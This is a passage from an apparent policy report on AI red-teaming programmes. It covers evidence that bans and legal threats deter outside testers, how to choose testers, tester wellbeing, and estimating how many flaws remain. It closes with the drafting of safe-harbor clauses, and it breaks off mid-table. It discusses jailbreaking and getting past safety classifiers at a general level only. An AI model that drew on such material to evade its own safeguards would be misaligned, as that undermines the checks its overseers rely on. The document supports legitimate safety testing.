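How much the public loses depends on how well findings from one model apply to another. Some attacks work on many models, so a researcher who finds one on Llama may also learn something about a closed system. But a downloaded model comes without the classifiers a company runs around its own product. Someone who wants to know whether Fable 5's biology classifier works has to test Fable 5. As companies rely more on such safeguards, research on downloaded models reveals less about the products most people use.

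### Findings that stay private

Some researchers finish the work and then say nothing. In the comments that Gamero-Garrido and colleagues collected, one person had destroyed their notes, a group had taken the files off its website, and a third participant "sat on a vuln for a decade". Park and Thomas's interviewees also described withholding findings. *Above the Parapets*, a summary of their study by the advocacy group disclose.io, quotes one who had withdrawn a conference talk.

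A private collection of unreported flaws is dangerous because criminals or a foreign government may try to buy or steal it. *Above the Parapets* mentions three researchers who were offered "life-changing money" for the flaws they had found and for their silence. One told Pisaniello and colleagues about considering the offer before refusing it. The advocacy group, which campaigns for changes in the law, says that such stockpiling is happening "at scale", but interviews with 36 people selected for their legal troubles can't support that.

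A larger survey suggests that few researchers stay completely silent about the flaws they find. In 2016 a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, collected answers from 414 security researchers in 51 countries. According to NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, only 4 percent usually kept their discoveries to themselves, and 92 percent usually reported them to the company or a third party.

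In the same survey, 60 percent of respondents said fear of legal action made them hesitate before reporting a flaw. They could select as many reasons as they liked, and the figure would include people who hesitated but still reported the flaw. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might push people away from their usual way of reporting. The group had advertised the survey through the press, social media and industry contacts, and expected most participants to have dealt with disclosure already. People who never report flaws were unlikely to hear about the survey.

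The journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026), one of whom uses a pseudonym, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists for *Under Pressure* between December 2025 and January 2026. Of those who had received a legal threat, 63 percent did not retract or change their work. Yet 44 percent of respondents said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting, including some who had never received one. The 44 percent includes people who feared threats from criminals, so it overstates the fear of companies.

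About half of the researchers in this sample had received a legal threat, compared with 22 percent in 2017. This is weak evidence that threats have become more common, because Doe and Whittaker recruited people with an announcement about threats. Their result is most useful as evidence of how people respond after receiving a threat. Most carried on, but a substantial minority gave in, sometimes because an employer decided for them. One researcher had delayed publication because the company "didn't want to deal with legal intimidation".

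Longpre and colleagues describe people in AI who share sensitive findings only with close colleagues, which makes the work harder for others to repeat. They may have reasons other than fear of the company. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports on interviews with researchers who limited what they disclosed for several reasons, including risks to third parties and to their own reputations. Someone with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons should hesitate to publish it even if she has nothing to fear from the company, but she should still report it privately. Nobody has counted how many AI testers fail to report such findings.

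### Findings published without warning

The last possible effect is the easiest to observe, since the finding is public, but it is hard to trace to bans or threats. In NTIA's survey, only 4 percent of researchers usually published first. But more than a quarter had at least once made a flaw public after a response deadline had passed, and another 20 percent had seriously considered it, mostly because the company had been silent. While 95 percent expected the company at least to tell them when it had fixed the problem, only 58 percent said it had told them.

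Fear plays a part in some cases. A few participants in the 2017 survey released their findings anonymously, and one gave the data to a journalist. An anonymous researcher can still warn the company, but they will find it harder to agree on a disclosure date, and the company will find it harder to ask how the attack works. A threat can also backfire. One participant saw a legal threat as an attempt to scare them into silence and "did the exact opposite".

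AI jailbreaks that first appear on X and xAI's failure to answer Barton-Cooper's report fit the pattern in NTIA's survey, in which people go public because nobody answers them. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers also disagree about whether they should notify a company at all, which would lead some to go public even if nobody were afraid. This effect has the weakest evidence of the four. A company that wants advance warning should probably start by answering the reports it receives.

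### Complaints about blocked work in 2026

The complaints that followed Fable 5's launch in June 2026 and its return in July, including Katie Moussouris's, came mostly from people who wanted to use the model to find flaws in other software, not in the model itself, and whose requests set off its filters.

These complaints are credible, because Anthropic admits that the filters stop some harmless work. But Anthropic meant the filters to block penetration testing, so a professional with a signed contract from a client got the same refusal as everyone else. She loses time or switches to a less capable model, but unlike a researcher under a ban, she can still publish what she finds. Switching would have made little difference for the flaws in the Amazon report. It might make a large difference for harder work, and nobody has published a measurement of how many flaws went unfound.

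An account closure is more serious. A researcher known as log4j says that OpenAI closed his account in October for "Cyber Abuse". There is only his word for this, and neither it nor the label shows whether the company caught prohibited activity, enforced a rule against legitimate testing or made a mistake. Earlier in the year, a bug at OpenAI reportedly wrongly flagged some users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex for cyber abuse. OpenAI had also warned that its new monitoring might affect security professionals while the company adjusted it.

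One disputed closure is weak evidence about research in general. But it may influence other testers, who hear that a researcher lost his account and cannot find out whether he deserved to. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many accounts it closes for cyber abuse, how many owners appeal and how many get their accounts back.

### The case against a chilling effect

There is a good argument that this worry is exaggerated. Jailbreak research was flourishing when Longpre and colleagues warned that companies were suppressing research. To show how useful outside testing is, they cite about twenty papers from 2023 and early 2024 that attack or defend released models, including attacks that used persuasion, rarely spoken languages or automatically generated prompts. Several of these papers were by their own co-authors.

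They also concede that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. A seldom enforced rule may frighten a newcomer who reads the terms of service, but experienced testers know what they can do without being punished. Anyone still worried can download a model and attack it on their own computer.

The twenty published papers are enough to refute the strongest claim, that bans had shut down independent testing of AI. But bans may still have reduced it. With better protection, there might have been thirty papers, or only twenty-one. We also can't tell from the list which topics are missing, and that matters more than the number of papers. If a dozen teams are already attacking chatbots with reworded text prompts, a thirteenth will mostly find what the others found. But if only two teams are testing whether an assistant with access to a bank account can be tricked, losing one would halve the number working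 on that problem.

Lax enforcement is also unreliable protection. It works best for people who have friends in the field, or at the company, to tell them which rules matter. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. A student in a country with no such contacts has only the written terms to go by. A company can also start enforcing its terms at any time, perhaps just after a government forces a competitor to withdraw its product.

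The threat of a ban in the terms of service mainly deters people who read the terms, take them seriously and have something to lose, and who would have followed reasonable rules anyway. A company might reply that some deterrence is healthy because careless people should not be attacking AI models, but these threats don't deter careless people in particular. A participant quoted by Pisaniello and colleagues pointed out that real adversaries don't stop because the terms forbid an attack. An actual ban can still slow an attacker.

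Pisaniello and colleagues found that some researchers carried on despite the legal risk, most often because they saw the work as a public service. This is admirable, but a company would be unwise to count on it, because those who persist may be the ones with tenure, savings or a good lawyer.

### How to find out

AI companies have banned good-faith testers, and legal fear has stopped some software research. Both claims are well enough established to plan around. It is plausible, but not established, that bans have noticeably reduced AI testing or steered it away from dangerous topics. This uncertainty matters to programme designers, who have to weigh the benefits of a safe harbor against the lawyers' time it takes and the possibility that it may help a few attackers.

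One way to find out is to compare research before and after a policy change. OpenAI's wider safe harbor of January 2024 could be used for this, because it changed one company's promise on a known date. As an invented example, suppose researchers published 40 papers testing OpenAI's models in the year before and 70 in the year after, while papers testing competitors' models rose from 40 to 55. The growth of the field would account for about 15 of the 30 extra papers on OpenAI's models, and the promise might account for the other 15.

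The policy change is only one possible explanation for an increase in research. OpenAI also released new models in 2024, and new models attract researchers. Many researchers may never have heard that the policy had changed. Papers take months to write, so some of those published after the change would have been started before it. A careful study would therefore record when each project started and count papers by topic as well as in total. If the policy's promise removed a real fear, the largest increase should be in the kinds of testing it newly covered.

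The 2017 permission experiment would be easier to repeat. A few academics and independent researchers could write to every large AI company, describe the same harmless test and ask for approval. Within a few months they would know which companies answer, what conditions they set, and whether a university address still helps. Researchers could also run a better survey by drawing names at random from doctoral programmes in machine learning and security, instead of advertising for people with experience of threats. They could ask each person about the last project they dropped and why. This would reach some of the people whom Longpre and colleagues knew they had missed.

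The best evidence would come from a lottery among qualified applicants, held by a company that has more applicants than it can accept. The company could promise the winners that it won't close their accounts for testing within the rules, and leave the others under its ordinary terms. A year later, independent researchers could compare what each group had started, published and reported. They would have to question the losers as well as search for their papers, because some would have moved to another company's model and others would have kept testing without permission.

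## Deciding who tests: employees, contractors, invited experts and the public

A company setting up a testing programme can employ staff, hire contractors, invite experts or a government institute, offer bounties, or rely on independent researchers who test its models on their own initiative. Contracts vary, but the testers with the most access to a system have usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and those who can talk freely often have no more access than an ordinary customer.

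| Tester | Access | Independence | Pay | Right to publish | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red teamer | Deepest, including unreleased models | Low | Salary | Only with the company's approval | Managers soften the test, or she searches where colleagues expect |
| Contractor | Whatever the task requires | Low | By the hour or task | Usually none | He hurries, or avoids upsetting the client |
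| Invited expert or government institute | Varies, sometimes close to a staff member's | Moderate to high | A fee, free use of the model, or public funding | Negotiated | The company invites them late or shows them too little |
| Bounty participant | The public product or a test version | Fairly high, within the company's scope | Only for valid findings | Depends on the programme's rules | She looks only for what pays |
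| Independent researcher | The public product | Highest | A university, a grant or nobody | Free, unless she has agreed to limits | She loses her account or keeps quiet |

### Staff and contractors

A staff red teamer can attack a model before its release, ask a colleague how a classifier works and check later whether a fix has held. One who mostly writes prompts may be called an adversarial prompt engineer. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (July 2026), for example, is a posting for a staff job testing all the company's products with attacks that combine several techniques. The engineer also works out how to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One job board lists the salary as $320,000 to $405,000 a year, but another gives only the lower figure.

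Few small companies could match that salary. In their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues at Microsoft (2024) expect many small companies to buy testing from specialist firms instead. They also compare the working arrangements behind red teaming. Employees usually have secure jobs and understand the technology, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from raising concerns in public.

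Employees also know the system too well. One participant in *Organization Matters* said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws in that training, and so walk into the defenders' trap. Other employees had little choice in what they tested. A tester at a social media company worked from an assigned list of keywords, and his team discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be "the second least compliant" in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

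Contractors can lack independence too, because they depend on their clients. In two of the worst stories in the study, the client wanted the product to pass. On the fifth day of one test, a contractor's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win and save everyone trouble. Another contractor's team found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather prediction system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the team to stop.

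The researchers interviewed only 17 people, all working in China and more than half with under a year's experience, so these accounts can't establish how common such pressure is. But testing as late as they describe would create that pressure almost anywhere. Eleven participants said testing came after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding that late makes the company miss its launch date. If a company brings testers in at the design stage, its managers have less reason to want them to fail.

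Contractors are most useful when a company needs many people or languages quickly. In an early experiment, Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and told them to "make the AI behave badly", as Gillespie and colleagues recount. Such workers are cheaper than staff, but bad terms can make their testing worse. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelancer who helped train AI models describes a client that cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay from anyone who ran over. A tester on those terms would give up after a few refusals and could miss a flaw that appears only after dozens of attempts.

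OpenAI dismissed several contractors who were helping to train its models because they used AI to do the work, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. In red teaming, using AI isn't always cheating. One tester in *Organization Matters*, for example, had ChatGPT rewrite a piece of misinformation in many versions. But a company that pays for human ingenuity should know when testers are using AI instead.

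Poverty also makes it risky for testers to be frank. Vermes reports in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* that research by the Communications Workers of America, an American trade union, found that 22 percent of the AI data workers it studied had experienced homelessness. The union campaigns for these workers, most of whom label or rate data instead of attacking models. Still, a tester who can't pay next month's rent is unlikely to insist that a client's product is unsafe. A company that wants honest results should pay testers for the hours they work, whatever they find, and promise them enough weeks of work to learn the system.

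### Invited experts and outsiders

Invited experts can judge answers that staff can't, such as whether instructions for a nerve agent would work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists more past exercises with subject experts than with crowdworkers. According to Gillespie and colleagues, OpenAI sought help from more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, though mostly from cybersecurity and online safety. They say companies often offer such people prestige, free use of the model or job prospects instead of money. Unpaid experts will tend to be those who can afford to work for nothing.

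Experts can also be wrong about how people use a product. *Organization Matters* describes a company that built a therapy chatbot with help from psychologists. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but many users were confused or annoyed when a chatbot sent them. The company needed to test with users as well as psychologists.

A government institute can get much more access to a system than most outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) non-public tools and details of safeguards, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute doesn't depend on either company for its budget, so it can deliver bad news without risking its funding. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a company that dislikes the news could give the institute less access next time.

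Bounty participants and independent researchers see less, but there are many more of them. The volunteers at the 2023 DEF CON event included novices and children, and came from a wider range of backgrounds than most company teams. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies must agree to give such events access, and that the findings lead to changes only if the companies choose to act.

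Bounty participants investigate the company's questions because it pays only for answers to those. Independent researchers can ask questions the company would rather avoid, such as whether its image generator copies films. A company can't assign this role, but it can avoid punishing the people who take it on. It also needs someone to read their reports, so if it can afford only one kind of tester, it should start with employees.

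### What a staff job needs

A job posting tells an applicant about duties and pay, but the tester also needs a document to show to a colleague who wants to know why she is attacking the company's chatbot. For an invented company, it might contain these terms:

1. The head of security authorizes the tester to attack the company's AI systems. Nobody may penalize her for succeeding.
2. She may attack the customer chatbot and its test version until 31 December. She may not touch customers' data, the payment system or anything that belongs to another company.
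3. She reports to the head of security, who has no responsibility for launch dates. She may take a serious finding straight to the chief executive.
4. She uses three accounts, which the abuse-monitoring team has on a list.
5. She stops once an answer shows that the safeguard has failed, and stores it where only four named people can open it. She does not try to produce material that is illegal to make.
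6. She may refuse a subject without giving a reason. She spends at most 90 minutes at a time on disturbing material, and the company pays for a therapist who does not report to it.

The reporting line is the hardest of these to get right. A product manager who also manages the tester can delay her work or decide that a finding is minor. One solution is to place testers in a different part of the company. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* describes a research team inside the company's policy organization. The red team engineer in the July posting belongs to the Safeguards team, which also builds monitoring systems. That puts her outside the product teams and close to people who can fix what she finds, but she may have to criticize her own colleagues' work. A company with two or three testers can't create a separate department, but it can let them go to someone above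 their manager.

The monitoring team must know which accounts staff testers use, because its systems may act before anyone can explain. An Anthropic job posting for software engineers on the same team includes building monitors that could take automated action against business customers who misuse its models. A staff tester's traffic would look like misuse. The company should let the monitors record her attacks and block only the penalty. If she spends a week asking for fraudulent bank messages and no alert appears, she has also found a flaw in the monitoring.

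Exempting accounts also creates a risk, because a criminal who stole one could attack without interruption. Each exemption should therefore name one person and expire on a fixed date.

The rule on dangerous outputs limits harm inside the company. A tester who gets the first steps of a weapon recipe has already shown that the safeguard failed, and the remaining steps would only create a document that somebody could leak. A specialist who needs more of the answer to judge its severity should ask for it and record why.

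### Reading disturbing material

*Organization Matters* found that most of the companies it studied offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. Another said that her company gradually moved women to work on AI-generated pornography after men who disliked the work left or changed jobs. Managers considered the women less likely to quit.

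The best figures on exposure to harmful material come from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people paid to moderate content, label data or red team AI systems. In 2023 the researchers surveyed 67 workers, including nine red teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red teamers. The red teamers in the survey were exposed to the material for a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Most participants overall spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it.

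Working fewer hours may not reduce a red teamer's distress, because she helps to create what she reads. One participant read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors talk and then brought that language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful answers, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red teamer found it easier to run a prepared list of prompts because someone else had thought of them. A company could offer such lists to testers who want them, though their testing would be less original.

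Across all 67 participants, longer exposure was associated with worse sleep. The correlation was 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for hours at a stretch, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single survey can't show that the exposure caused the poor sleep. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, so most of these workers do not seem to have been seriously ill, but the survey would have missed people too distressed to stay in the job.

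Everyone in the survey had access to professional support. About 72 percent had used it, but only five of the nine red teamers had. Nine people are too few to establish a rate, but enough to make a manager wary of assuming that nobody needs a service that goes unused. Gillespie and colleagues see this error in claims that a testing event was safe because no one visited the therapists on call. A worker who needs support may not use it because she worries that her employer will hear about the visit, or because she doesn't have the time.

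Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that acting out harm can hurt a person even when she knows she isn't interacting with a real person. They cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a simulated learner, even though they knew she was not real. The effect was weaker, but still measurable, when the learner communicated only by text, much as a chatbot does. The experiment measured stress during the task, so it doesn't show whether months of red teaming cause lasting illness.

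Pendse and colleagues take their remedies from other professions. Actors who play violent characters talk through the role afterwards and use small rituals to leave it behind. Red teamers could talk through their work in the same way, and use a separate computer profile for attacks so that the work has a clear end. Social workers suffer less when their cases vary, so managers could rotate the subjects each red teamer tests. Some newsrooms employ a person who knows the work and can tell struggling colleagues where to find help.

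Nobody has tested these measures on red teamers. Most cost little, so a company can adopt them now and drop the ones its testers dislike. The 90-minute limit in the list above is also a guess, based on what red teamers in the survey typically did, and a tester should be able to stop sooner.

### How open a programme should be

In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave advice on inviting the public to attack safeguards, drawing partly on AISI's experience as a judge in a public contest to attack AI agents. They recommended that a company review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before opening a programme, and that the programme's scope be clear enough for participants to know what counts as success. They also asked for reports that are easy to track and reproduce.

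The order matters because, unless staff test first, outsiders will spend their first weeks reporting problems that staff could have found quickly, and the company may have to pay for each report. The agencies also want sound security practices in place beforehand. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a company without them might mishandle the reports it receives.

They also warned that sorting and managing reports could involve significant overheads, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Suppose a public programme attracts 320 reports in its first month, and an employee needs an hour to repeat each test and answer the sender. That would be a month of full-time work for two people. If the company instead invited 20 researchers who sent three reports each, one person could handle them in a week and a half.

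The agencies left open how public a programme should be. They suggested that open programmes bring more varied findings, that invitation-only programmes make risk easier to manage, and that a mixture might combine these advantages. In a mixed programme, anyone can take part, but trusted testers get extra access.

*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) describes four types of programme, from most to least open. A public programme advertises all its details. A registered programme shows them only to researchers who have joined the platform hosting it, and can require an identity check. An application programme gives limited information until the company accepts a researcher. An invitation-only programme is visible only to the researchers invited.

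Parsons, Intigriti's chief operating officer, considers the choice between public and private programmes strategic. Few people yet have the skills to test AI safeguards, which favours inviting testers, but many researchers acquire these skills in public programmes. He suggests using a public programme with a narrow scope to find people to invite to a private one. This is sensible advice, but Intigriti would also benefit from selling two programmes, and Parsons says much less about the overheads.

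When deciding who tests, a company should give more weight to the danger of the subject than to the general merits of openness. Finding out whether a chatbot insults people from different countries takes a wide variety of testers, and a published insult does limited harm, so the company should open that programme to almost anyone. Testing for biological weapons takes a few people who can recognize a workable answer and keep it secret, so the company should invite them and check who they are. Testing on most other subjects can begin by invitation and open up as the staff learn how many reports they can read.

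### Measuring what outsiders add

After a few months, the company will want to know whether the outside testers were worth the trouble. Suppose staff have found 40 flaws and outsiders 30, including 12 that both groups found. The company then knows of 58 different flaws, 18 of which only the outsiders found.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws exist. Of the outsiders' 30 flaws, staff had already found 12, or 40 percent. If the outsiders' finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, then staff have found about 40 percent of the total. Their 40 flaws would be 40 percent of 100:

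40 × 30 / 12 = 100

About 42 flaws would therefore remain unknown. Biologists use the same calculation, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see how many in a later catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also applied this family of methods to software faults.

The estimate assumes that the two groups search independently, which testers rarely do. If both look in the same obvious places, their findings overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose a model has 300 flaws, 50 obvious and 250 obscure. Staff find 30 obvious flaws and 10 obscure ones, while outsiders find 20 obvious and 10 obscure. By chance, they would have about 12 obvious flaws in common (30 × 20 / 50) and probably no obscure ones. The company would then estimate a total of 100 flaws (40 × 30 / 12),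 a third of the true number.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company tells outsiders to avoid everything its staff have tested, the overlap might fall to 3, and the estimate would rise to 400.

The result also depends on which findings count as the same flaw. Two testers may use one trick in different languages, or get the same forbidden answer by unrelated methods. If a reviewer defines a match more loosely and finds 20 instead of 12, the estimate drops from 100 flaws to 60. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing (testing a program with many automatically generated inputs) because of the matching problem and the lack of independence. The same objections apply to jailbreaks, so a company should treat the estimate as a rough warning and never tell the public that it has "found 58 percent of the flaws".

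A company can make the estimate a little more trustworthy by giving both groups the same version of the model for the same weeks and keeping each group's results from the other. It should decide what counts as the same flaw before anyone compares the lists. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another check, in which the company plants flaws and counts how many its testers find. In a private test version, for example, it could switch off one classifier for ten narrow subjects. If testers notice only two of the ten, they have probably missed many real flaws too.

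The 18 new flaws matter more than the estimated 100 in deciding whether to keep the outsiders. If reading all the outsiders' reports took 360 hours, each new flaw required 20 hours of staff time, plus any bounty. The company should compare that with what its staff would find in another 360 hours. The staff's average so far will overstate this, since they found the easiest flaws first. If they needed 160 hours last month to find two new flaws, or 80 hours each, the outsiders are worth keeping unless their 18 flaws are all trivial.

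## Writing the permission: what may be tested and what the company promises

An outside tester, unlike a staff tester, has no job terms to show that her work is authorized, so she has to rely on what the company has published. The company therefore has to state which systems and which kinds of failure she may test, and what it promises if she keeps to the rules. The main promise is the legal safe harbor, whose value depends on what the company could otherwise sue her for.

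### The legal risks

Breach of contract is the easiest claim for a company to bring against a tester, because she asks the AI system for output that the usage policy forbids and keeps a record of doing so. If she produced one fraudulent letter and reported it, the company might struggle to show that the breach caused it any loss, but defending the lawsuit would be expensive for her even if she won.

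The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking statute, also lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Many violations are crimes as well. Longpre and colleagues believe AI developers could use the statute against researchers who use a model in unintended ways, though they note that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI. A tester who types a reworded request into a chatbot, using her own account and the text box the company provides, has broken a rule about what to ask for, but it isn't obvious that she has exceeded her access. Her position is much weaker if she gets an assistant to open another customer's files.

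Copyright law adds a less obvious risk. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally bans people from getting around the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. A company could argue that its model is copyrighted software and that its filters control access to it. That argument looks weak for a filter that only screens answers, since the tester already has permission to use the model, but she would need a lawyer to make that case. Circumvention can also be a crime when done "willfully and for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain". A tester hoping for a bounty is working for money, so she has an extra reason to get permission in writing.

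### What the Justice Department's policy leaves out

The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research removes only part of this risk, because it is an instruction to federal prosecutors about one statute. Companies can still sue under that statute, and a judge in a civil case would apply the statute rather than the policy. State prosecutors can still enforce their own computer-crime laws. The department could also change the policy without a vote in Congress. Longpre and colleagues therefore say that a guarantee against prosecution may require legislation.

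The policy also may not cover all AI testing. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and disclosure programmes for other organizations, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI systems. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." HackerOne had its own framework to promote, but Cohen's reading is sound, since a chatbot that writes hate speech may have no security flaw.

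### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, can grant three-year exemptions from section 1201 for certain uses. Good-faith security research already has one. Longpre and colleagues report that in 2023 petitioners asked for another that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the office to extend the security exemption to AI safety. But the office's final rule of October 2024 denied an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*.

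Supporters couldn't renew that request in the current round, because the renewal procedure covers only exemptions that the office granted last time. They had to file a new petition by 24 August 2026. On 28 October the office sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes and opened them for comment, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). That summary names only one of the ten classes, the repair of computer programs, so it doesn't show whether AI research is among the others.

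Someone drafting a permission now is unlikely to be able to rely on an exemption for AI research before October 2027, when the exemptions from this round are due to start. Comments continue until 22 March 2027. The office intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again, so security researchers should keep theirs.

Even a successful petition would only partly protect AI testers, because a company could still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. And any company can remove the section 1201 risk for its own testers now by promising not to bring a claim under that section.

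### The promises, clause by clause

Longpre and colleagues drafted a model safe harbor for AI developers in 2024. HackerOne (2026) announced another, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January. It accompanies the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which HackerOne has offered for ordinary software since 2022, and customers can adopt either or both.

A safe harbor should begin by authorizing the research. In the text by Longpre and colleagues, the company declares that it considers the tester's work "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. The declaration discourages a lawsuit. It also gives the tester a good answer to a prosecutor, because the offence depends on a lack of authorization, although it can't bind the prosecutor. HackerOne points out that many privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized activity, so a clear authorization may also help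 the company show that a tester's brief view of customer data was not a reportable breach.

The 2024 wording authorizes "security research", but the same document lets the tester investigate any behaviour that the usage policy forbids. A hostile lawyer could use this small flaw to argue that the authorization doesn't cover research on hate speech. HackerOne avoids the problem by treating AI research as a separate category, which includes getting past safety measures and looking for unintended outputs.

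The company then has to waive any terms that conflict with the authorization, or it will permit jailbreaks in one document and forbid them in another. Longpre and colleagues propose that the company waive restrictions in both its terms of use and its usage policy, but only for research under the disclosure policy. HackerOne's framework offers "limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service", and GitHub has a similar exemption for research that breaks "certain restrictions in our site policies". Testers need to know which restrictions are waived, so a company could name them, for instance the bans on producing prohibited content, sending prompts by script and trying to get past safeguards.

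The promise not to sue should also cover threats, since a letter from a lawyer can end a project without a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues include both, and add a separate promise not to claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But these promises protect only researchers who comply with the rules, and someone who sends hundreds of prompts will eventually break one by accident, for example by continuing for an hour after the test period ends. Other companies should copy GitHub's terms, which cover accidental violations as well as good-faith ones and include a promise not to notify law enforcement about them.

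Someone other than the company that authorized the test may also sue. Suppose a shop's website has a chatbot that runs on a model rented from an AI developer. The shop can authorize a tester to attack the chatbot, but the developer has not agreed to the test and sees only forbidden requests arriving through the shop's account. HackerOne's framework applies only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, so the shop should get the developer's consent first or limit the test to its own part of the product.

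Both model texts commit the shop to helping the tester if the developer sues anyway. Under the 2024 version, the shop would "take steps to make known" that she had acted in good faith. HackerOne's announcement refers to supporting researchers against such claims. Support could mean a letter confirming that the shop authorized the test or payment for a lawyer, which could cost far more, so the shop should specify which it means.

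### Who decides what good faith is

Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important condition. They object to policies that let the company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, because a company embarrassed by a finding could then decide that the researcher hadn't. But their model text doesn't name anyone else to make that decision.

HackerOne goes a little further. It says that an organization should not decide alone whether a test was in good faith, and that the two sides should try to agree. If they can't, they should look to best practices and standards. But people who disagree about good faith may well disagree about best practice too. A company could avoid a stalemate by naming an outside mediator in advance, from a list that researchers have had a chance to criticize. Either side could still go to court, but few doctoral students can afford to.

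Short phrases can also give the company discretion. A 2025 IBM policy requires researchers to allow the company a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", to fix a flaw before they publish. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. That could exclude a researcher whose purpose is to measure how often a safeguard works.

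HackerOne also recommends that companies not withdraw protection from research already done, and that protection cover testing done before the researcher accepts the terms. Many programmes ask researchers to accept the terms when they submit a report, after they have finished testing.

A company may fear that such promises will protect criminals. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who breaks the law or the testing rules can't rely on it. This is convincing for lawsuits, because a company can still sue once it has the facts. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because waiting to suspend an account gives an attacker more attempts, so protection from suspension needs a separate promise.

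It is unclear how many companies have made these legal promises. HackerOne calls its Gold Standard "widely adopted", but pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) put adoption at 29 percent of the programmes in HackerOne's public directory. Nobody appears to have checked that count. HackerOne now turns the Gold Standard on by default for new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version, so a tester who sees a safe harbor badge should check which version it covers.

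### What no company can waive

A company can waive only its own legal claims against a researcher. A film studio can still sue over a copied character, and a customer can still complain about a breach of her privacy. The company also can't exempt anyone from criminal law. Its authorization helps with offences that depend on unauthorized access, but not when the content itself is illegal.

Sexual images of children are the clearest case of content that a company's permission cannot make legal to generate. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for red teaming that involves illegal content. Until a tester's government does, a permission that covers "all harmful outputs" could lead her to commit a serious crime, believing the company had allowed it.

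The permission should therefore forbid any attempt to produce such images. It should also require a tester who produces one by accident to stop, make no copies and contact a named person at once. The company can still test part of the safeguard, for example by having its own staff run written requests through the classifier with the image generator disconnected. Its lawyers should approve even that, because some countries also restrict written material.

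### What AI companies accept

Even with a good safe harbor, a tester needs to know what it covers. Adopting one of HackerOne's safe harbors doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can display the AI badge without including its chatbot in the systems outsiders may test.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the public policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists by the research firm Gartner, which excluded businesses that had merely added a chatbot to their websites. They searched bounty platforms, the files in which websites publish security contacts, search engines and each company's own site. They found 168 policies and divided them into parts, such as scope and legal protection.

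Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers extracted 422 passages from these companies' policies and classified each one. Two of them independently classified the same 100 passages to check the method. Their agreement score was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Thirty-six percent of the companies had no public reporting channel, not even an email address, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Among companies that make the underlying models, 48 percent mentioned AI and 8 percent lacked a channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 percent contained a safe harbor clause, compared with 18 percent of the others.

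Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies accepted or excluded particular flaws:

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
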